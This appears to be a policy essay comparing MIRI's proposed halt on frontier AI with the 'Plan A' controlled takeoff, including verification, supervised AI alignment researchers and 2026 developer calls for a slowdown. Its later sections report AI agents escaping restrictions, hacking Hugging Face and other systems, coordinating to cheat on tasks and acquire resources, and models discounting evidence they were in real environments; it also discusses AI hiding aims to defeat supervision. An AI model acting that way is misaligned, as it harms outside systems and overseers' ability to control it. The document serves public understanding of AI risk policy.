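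*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how well such checks might work. Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, lists 28 possible measures, five of which prevent violations or encourage compliance rather than detect anything. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. An AI agreement could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. At known AI organizations, Scher favours software that reads all the code and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.

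The evidence on computing power is less encouraging. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the agreement, of the new techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques with less than the capacity of 8 H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The agreement would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a cluster could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 17 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

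A secret group would still struggle to make full use of what it discovered. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full benefit only at scale. The group would need a large cluster to find out which ideas work at scale, and nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. Legal penalties and social stigma would also deter most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress in algorithms slowed in the same proportion, a threefold improvement would take ten to a hundred years instead of one.

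That hopeful estimate may not hold once AI systems do the research. A government can interview a few thousand scientists and watch where they work, but anyone with the right files and enough chips can run copies of an AI that does the same work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems in a secret data centre could then develop and test new methods without any human experts who might report it. He considers such data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify the restrictions.

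Governments could also abuse these powers. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They think the present course is worse in this respect, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison assumes that, without the agreement, somebody would build one and keep control of it. Scher and colleagues also accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and people would miss some of the benefits of better AI.

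### Countries that refuse or leave

The agreement would deny countries outside it AI chips and the machines that make them, unless the technical body made an exception. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, refuse visas to its citizens or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The draft describes such attacks as self-defence. A country that carried one out would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, limit the harm to civilians and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would judge afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

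Scher and colleagues say all this openly because they think clear threats are more likely to deter. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but if China or the United States broke the agreement, its rival could not bomb the data centres without risking nuclear war.

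A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. MIRI does not expect this to be enough in every case, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The draft leaves out a stronger measure that MIRI mentions, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

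MIRI also recognizes that the agreement might fail because a member cheats in secret. Leaders who suspected this might have to either let a hidden project continue or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Getting to a halt and ending it

Scher and colleagues describe one path to the agreement in six stages, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. First, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then tell each other about their most powerful systems and largest planned training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance. The halt begins in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and on problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, before building superintelligence safely in the sixth.

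The agreement would offer no protection against a sudden jump in capabilities during the first three stages, because frontier development could continue through them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against taking smaller steps first for a similar reason. It says the situation is already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it is too late. The staged path is a concession to how governments usually reach arms control agreements.

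The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the danger compared with the current race, but they want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. Before lifting the halt, leaders might require an alignment field that had solved problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. The draft articles do not include these conditions. The Executive Council would review the agreement every three years and could change it only by consensus, so either country could prevent the halt from ending.

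### How the halt deals with sudden capability generalization

The halt is meant to stop people from building a system that would go through a jump in capabilities, not to keep a system aligned through one, so it would not pass Soares's test. In the earlier formula for the risk, a halt lowers the chance of a jump but not the chance of failure if one happens. If a jump happened anyway, inspectors could order a pause or switch off the chips, provided they noticed in time and the system had not already escaped their control.

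The halt therefore depends on its own assumption about how much training compute a jump requires. MIRI writes that by adopting the agreement's limits, the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that later illegal research would not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

DeepMind's continuity assumption is a comparable gamble, but it has to hold for systems larger than any that exist, while MIRI's assumption concerns a range that developers passed years ago. If companies have already used the best algorithms in runs hundreds of times larger without losing control, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the same algorithms is unlikely to go wrong. It still could, for example if someone combined techniques that companies had kept secret from one another.

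MIRI's assumption is harder to defend for models that already exist. Soares expected much of an AI's new competence to come from outside training. The draft counts a process as training only if it adjusts a model's parameters, so a model that became more capable by keeping notes and building on its own discoveries would use no training FLOP. People could also train existing models further, up to 10^23 FLOP, or find prompts that brought out unexpected abilities.

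Scher and colleagues recognize the problem with prompting and want the technical body to watch for such gains. But tests would reveal a gain only after it happened.

The authors also thought it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, a halt would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive inspections. AI may already have reached that point, since METR guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If the agreement took effect now with its original limits on training, people could keep running models much stronger than those the authors had in mind. Inspectors would have to monitor what people used the models for, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher lists both measures, but he thinks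 monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant chip. He also thinks existing ways of making a model unable to do AI research are not robust.

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warned that new ways of developing AI could defeat it. They saw an early sign of this in reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computing power after training. Today's leading systems are built with deep learning, and a different approach might need far less computing power for training. If superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, sixteen H100s could train it in under two hours, and the agreement would not require anyone to report the training run. The research restrictions could extend to other approaches, but a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to pursue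 one.

The problem would return when the halt ended, because leaders would have to decide that a superintelligence was safe to build using evidence about how AI behaves from systems that had never gone through a sudden jump in capability. MIRI rejects such evidence when OpenAI relies on it. A halt would give researchers time to find something better, such as a theory that predicts how a system's goals change as its abilities grow, but they might not find one.

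Governments would also have to want the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist, but argues that support for a policy is often missing until an event such as a near miss suddenly creates it. However, waiting for such an event weakens the limits. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it chose the limits. If training became three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model that had previously taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

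## Whether a halt is the only adequate response

MIRI's halt would be costly and hard to enforce, so it matters whether a milder agreement would be enough. The main alternative to a halt among people who also fear a race is controlled takeoff, or Plan A, under which AI would keep becoming more capable, but slowly.

### Plan A

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave an early statement of the idea in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He ranked plans by how much political will they need. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years of safety work during a slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support.

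The AI Futures Project published the detailed version in July 2026 as a scenario with its own website. The nonprofit had become known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

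Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides audit. The planners estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Training pauses, then resumes with the research in the open, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. From the early 2030s the governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment.

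In July 2026 Kokotajlo discussed the plan at length in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, and rivals in many countries could catch up. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much. To be able to undo those gains, the United States and China would each hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips without attacking its homeland.

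The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo, one of the authors, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues had argued that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. By that standard, Kokotajlo's own estimate makes Plan A too dangerous, unless a halt would be just as likely to end badly. Kokotajlo thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

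MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that puts chips in declared data centres under inspection and prevents a race to superintelligence. Both also expect people to build superintelligence eventually. The AI Futures Project included a shutdown in its scenario as "Plan S", and said in a reply to readers under the announcement that it might even be better than Plan A. MIRI's Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. But once the chips are under control, MIRI would hold AI capability where it is, while the AI Futures Project would raise it.

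### Supervised AI as alignment researchers

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade. But he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion honest, expert-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person.

The difficulty is getting AI systems that do research honestly. At first, safety would depend on supervision rather than on the systems' good intentions. Operators would keep the systems in secure data centres, separately trained AI systems would monitor their work, and people would keep testing the safeguards. Researchers would use whatever reliable work the systems produced to make the next ones more trustworthy. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops before building one.

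Soares thinks this will probably fail. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment are "likely to converge on wrong answers". He expects the honest answer to be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects that people would press on regardless.

Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one, the AI systems at several companies openly warned that they probably could not align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win. However, that game began in a race, and the executives' excuse would be weaker under an agreement that also bound their rivals. Only about ten of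 the exercises began with the two governments already interested in a deal.

Another objection is that governments could not hold AI at expert level for years. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader argued that millions of such systems working would produce superintelligence within a few years, whether or not anyone intended it. The AI Futures Project replied to a similar comment that if supervision doesn't work at that level, governments should pause at a lower level where it does. The reader responded that this might mean going back to before the first reasoning models.

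The fallback is sensible, but it requires someone to notice that supervision is failing. Kokotajlo himself says a misaligned system might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers would discover the failure too late. And if the highest safe level were too low for useful alignment research, Plan A would become a halt.

### Whether a long agreement would hold

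Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown to break down eventually, after which AI progress would resume at full speed. Some people who have simulated such agreements in war games say the agreements often collapsed. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He writes that if the two sides do nothing for fifty years, they will probably end up back where they started.

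A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let c be the chance that a halt collapses before anyone has solved alignment, and r the chance of catastrophe in the race that follows. Leaving other dangers aside, a halt is safer than Plan A, at Kokotajlo's 15%, when

c × r < 0.15.

Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against people under present conditions. The halt is safer than Plan A if its chance of collapse is below 30% when r is 50%, or below about 17% when r is 90%. Soares would put the risk of Plan A far above 15%, in which case the halt would look safer even with a higher chance of collapse.

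A halt would also let a secret project eventually overtake everybody, whereas under Plan A governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to stay ahead of it. The planners calculate that a project using undetected chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In one branch of their scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has some 200 million in early 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% as much computing power as the open projects use for research. That would keep it slow only if progress depends mainly on computing power, and a new method that needed very little would remove the open projects' advantage.

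A reader of the announcement proposed making the halt much harder to reverse by having governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to reach another. Another reader supported the long estimate by citing China's effort to build its own advanced chip-making machine. That effort began around 2019, had reportedly produced a prototype by 2025, and was not aiming for working chips until 2028, even with the help of former ASML engineers.

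The AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world without AI, though it would give little advantage in a world full of it. The reader replied that spies would probably find the cluster, and that chips wear out in about five years. MIRI's draft doesn't require this kind of demolition, but it would ban research on better chips, which would limit how much faster a later race could go.

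Plan A has its own weakness, because it lets computing power accumulate and then relies on somebody being willing to destroy it. In one possible failure Kokotajlo describes, the United States announces that it has solved alignment and starts building superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced, but they do nothing because they think the result will probably be fine and don't want to wreck the world economy over something that may not happen. The American safety case then turns out to be wrong.

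The researcher Tom Davidson has suggested letting software improve while limiting new computing power, so that a broken agreement couldn't lead to such a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with that proposal, though he prefers his own because an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it exists.

### Whether a research ban would slow alignment

MIRI's draft would ban publishing or teaching restricted methods, while Plan A would require the companies to publish them.

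Supporters of controlled takeoff argue that alignment research needs capable systems to experiment on and plenty of computing power, so extra years without them are worth less. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Plan A, made a similar point against pauses in general, asking what anyone could have worked out about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. Larsen replied that Tabarrok had misread the plan, which would move quickly to expert-level AI and only then pause. That answers the objection to Plan A, but the objection still applies to a halt.

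A halt would prevent researchers from studying newer models. One reader of the announcement didn't consider this a great loss, because the work he trusted, by MIRI and by independent researchers such as Wentworth and Byrnes, uses very little computing power. He thought a limit on chips would slow dangerous research without affecting this work much. But in 2022 Soares expected theoretical work to take a century at its existing pace. A halt that relied on it would have to last longer than most arms control agreements have, unless many more people took up the work or somebody found a shortcut.

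Publishing a new technique also has risks, since it might make models that people have already downloaded much more capable, and no government could take it back. The AI Futures Project replies that outsiders need the details to check a company's safety case, and that secrecy would make it easier for those in charge to give AI hidden loyalties. It also expects companies to invest less in methods they would have to publish. According to a comment under the announcement, Romeo Dean has since conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress.

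One reader doubted that a system of national regulators could slow progress in algorithms more than twofold. He imagined an Indian company publishing an apparently minor improvement that a lenient regulator had approved. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter. The American safety agency, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, contacts its Indian counterpart, but by then European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme, and the president would have to threaten other leaders to get the technique withdrawn. The reader had more faith in governments' ability to control chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

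This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose capability ceiling requires many such judgements every year. MIRI's draft requires them too, since officials would decide which research to ban, but those officials could take the easier default of refusing anything they didn't understand.

### The way out of a halt

A common complaint about the halt is that the draft doesn't say what evidence should end it. Defenders answer that the Executive Council could begin to approve more capable systems once researchers had made a credible safety case, and that its members would know more by then than anyone drafting the rules today. The halt would then become a controlled takeoff, and the two sides would disagree mostly about how much alignment research should come before capability rises.

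MIRI hopes that more intelligent people will do that research. In the discussion of the announcement, one reader called human enhancement the obvious use of the extra time, and compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk. The AI Futures Project was less hopeful. It thought substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, because most people would wait to see how the first enhanced children turned out. It also shared Byrnes's doubt that more intelligence alone would help.

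Plan A has a more definite schedule, but ending its pause also depends on somebody deciding that alignment is solved. Alexander describes governments handing control of nuclear weapons and similar powers to aligned AI in about 2040. Those systems could then delay superintelligence until 2100 if they thought it necessary. If researchers haven't solved alignment, the pause at expert-level AI can continue indefinitely.

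In that case both plans would lead to an open-ended stop, and Plan A would reach it in a worse position. The world would have far more chips and AI systems capable of doing research. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 and everyone else lives on a dividend from what AI produces, so governments would find it hard to go back to weaker systems. Plan A's advantage would be several years of experiments on AI much closer to the kind they hoped to align.

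Soares also thinks that if leaders were unusually competent and lucky, attempting Plan A might produce evidence that convinced them to shut everything down, so trying it "doesn't look completely fatal".

### How a sudden jump would affect each plan

Most of these disagreements would matter less if everyone expected AI to improve smoothly. According to a comment under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people who are less worried than MIRI see little reason to expect a very rapid takeoff. If they thought one likely, they would agree that developers had to be much more careful about raising capabilities, since any training run might be the last.

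Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measures an AI system's ability. Call the level at which AI can do the hard parts of alignment research u, and the level at which it can defeat supervision d. Governments raise the ceiling in steps and stop once they reach u. If s is the largest amount by which ability can rise before anyone has a chance to check, the system could be almost s above u when they stop. They can be sure of staying below the dangerous level only if

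u + s ≤ d.

Kokotajlo believes that d is well above u. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous, which puts d at or below u, so no step would be small enough. But even if Kokotajlo is right, sudden capability generalization would defeat Plan A. It would make s large, so the system could go from too weak to help to too strong to supervise in one step. Controlled takeoff would then carry the same risk the halt is meant to avoid.

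Parts of Plan A are meant to keep each increase in capability small. Kokotajlo thinks that making models bigger by familiar methods adds only a little risk, while letting AI invent new methods could break the techniques that keep it aligned or under supervision, so the plan favours more computing power over better algorithms. This fits DeepMind's evidence for smooth progress, but it answers Soares's worry about competence gained outside training less well, because billions of AI researchers building on one another's discoveries would be a likely source of such competence.

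Kokotajlo's 15% also limits how much of the risk can come from jumps. If a jump has a 20% chance of happening, as Ngo estimates, and Plan A does nothing to lower that chance, then jumps alone would push the risk above 15% if supervision always failed in them. So the plan's supporters need either a lower estimate for jumps or good reason to think that supervision could still work during one.

A halt avoids raising capabilities from today's level to u, although it still carries a smaller risk from sudden jumps. That is a strong reason to prefer it for anyone who takes the possibility of a large jump seriously. But if someone expects small steps and a wide gap between u and d, a halt isn't the only adequate response, and the risk that it collapses may weigh more heavily against it.

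### Persuading governments

Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A is more politically feasible than a shutdown because it offers growth and medical advances instead of a loss. He isn't confident, and he says people in Washington know what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed things. He might switch to a shutdown if it proved easier to win. Some supporters of the halt doubt the difference is large, because most of the early steps are the same and voters who dislike the technology may prefer a ban to a plan that automates nearly every job.

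China's consent is uncertain under either plan. Mowshowitz quotes commentators who think China might accept an agreement that made it equal with the United States but would never accept one that kept it behind. He expects the terms to be hard to find, but notes that other agreements looked impossible until leaders had a strong enough reason to sign them.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested that the two sides of the wider debate agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown or pause, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept this because they expect the events never to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would honour the agreement, since developers have passed earlier warning signs with little hesitation. The agreement might also fail if capabilities jumped suddenly, before any of those events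 happened.

MIRI has continued to call for the halt itself, including in an article for *The Hill* that urged the US government to lead one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, he expects slowing AI development in the United States to slow it in China too.

Congress has begun to consider such rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a jump in capability could happen during training or internal use, before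 the company applied for approval.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A slowdown needs that power, and Plan A's rising ceiling would need something similar. The bill still falls well short of a halt, because capabilities could keep growing and the limits would bind only companies under American law. It is also a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months bring as much progress as 34 months did before October 2025.

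Diplomacy has produced less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These resemble the early stages of MIRI's hypothetical path to an agreement, during which frontier development continues. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks recorded this agreement, which would not limit how capable AI becomes. Neither government has committed to limiting training or allowing inspections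 of its data centres, which both the halt and Plan A require. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

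## The developers' calls for a slowdown in 2026

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies said within nine hours that frontier AI should advance more slowly. MIRI had not given them a method for keeping an AI aligned through a sudden jump in capabilities, and none adopted the halt it proposed. Their reasons are therefore evidence about whether developers will change course when their critics have no alternative plan.

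### From the summer's incidents to a resignation

The calls followed several months in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and soon got onto the internet. In July they started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July. The public learned from an investigation METR published in August that the situation was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

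In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz's newsletter reports as background that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, debated with one another, and chose leaders.

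Anthropic reported less severe incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned.

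These incidents support half of Soares's 2022 prediction, since trained good behaviour failed in situations the developers had not planned for. They are weaker evidence for the other half, a sudden spread of abilities, because the agents used hacking skills the developers were already testing.

By early September, some of OpenAI's leaders wanted to slow down. In *Pacing consensus* (2026), Sloan quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

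Three days after Sloan's post, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which by then had 169 million views. Some readers called it a marketing ploy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a firm conclusion after six weeks on the job.

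On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan, so safety may not have been its only reason to consider slowing down.

Amodei's essay appeared the next day. The resignation may have affected its timing, but people at OpenAI had been discussing a slowdown for weeks.

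### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

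His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as though the incident had happened to it.

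Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

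Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A common requirement to test models before release would be harder to negotiate, and a speed limit on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

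Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Under the proposed slowdown, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. This could help with fast but continuous progress, because developers would have longer to study each model before training the next. It would help less with a jump within a single training run, because waiting longer before the run does not make the jump smaller.

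Amodei also warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Yet he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If that is still roughly right, Amodei cannot get the time he wants without China's agreement, unless export controls on chips lengthen the American lead.

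### Why he had rejected a pause before

Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for how developers would use the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive or manipulate people to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought current models offered plenty of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

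Amodei asked the supporters of a pause for a plan, as people who make the tu quoque reply ask their critics for one. But he wanted only a use for the time, which is much less than a method that would keep an AI aligned through a sudden jump in capability. He changed his mind when he thought developers could use the time for experiments on the models they had built. A critic could have persuaded him earlier with a good research programme, even one that had not yet solved anything.

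During a pause in 2023, governments could also have started to register AI chips while there were far fewer of them, and researchers could have worked on theory that needs no advanced models. Amodei's argument also implies that a pause becomes worthwhile only once models can do some of the things that make them dangerous, which leaves less time to use it.

The experiments he has in mind rely on the continuity assumption, as OpenAI's iterative deployment does.

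Amodei had been much less sympathetic to calls for drastic action in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he warned against "doomerism", a term he used for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk as well as the belief that doom is inevitable. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He also argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop.

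By June, Amodei said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his earlier policy proposals were not enough. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

Amodei's view of a halt changed less than his view of a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

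### What the other executives endorsed

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted Amodei's essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with a post agreeing on the need to pace the frontier and saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Reece (2026) reproduces the post in *Pacing the frontier*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

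The four had agreed that AI development should slow down, but not by how much. Anthropic and OpenAI both made a specific promise to let outsiders watch their work. That access would make it possible to verify a slowdown, but would not by itself slow development.

Altman and Amodei also differed about how much had to wait for government action. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. He also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public on November 19, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

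The developers also had commercial and political reasons to endorse a slowdown. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing one may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms that others set. Members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race and was preparing to sell its shares. A company in that position may lose less from a slowdown than a rival that needs to catch up.

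This makes the executives' endorsements weak evidence of a change of course unless the companies also gave something up. It doesn't show that the executives' fears were insincere.

### The part the older critique played

Amodei says the acceleration of AI and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him. Pachocki's reason was that alignment and monitoring were not good enough for scaling at full speed. None of these reasons requires sudden capability generalization or depends on whether MIRI has an alignment plan.

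The timing also suggests that new evidence mattered more than the older argument. MIRI had been calling for a halt for more than two years, while frontier developers kept building more capable models. The executives endorsed a slowdown only after agents attacked real companies and AI began to speed up its own development.

MIRI may still have had an indirect influence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached many readers, and Coxon's warning about self-improving superintelligence resembles what they had said for years. But the resemblance does not show that they influenced him, since he had seen the work at two frontier developers himself and many people outside MIRI had also raised the danger.

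On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Soares restated his position in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026). He wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. He said the weaker view that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction had gone mainstream among AI researchers. If the leading companies were so worried, he asked, "why not just stop?"

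A day later he, Yudkowsky and Duncan Sabien marked the book's anniversary with a review of the year. They wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its Mythos model by March, and announced Project Glasswing in April to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. They harshly criticized OpenAI for how long it took to disclose what its agents had done.

A slowdown does not answer Soares's objection, which is to the companies' goal. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, taking two years longer to build one gives people two more years in which they might find out. Amodei thinks the extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Soares, who had abandoned his own research programme after several years, has much less reason to expect an answer in that time.

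### Trump, Sacks and the antitrust suit

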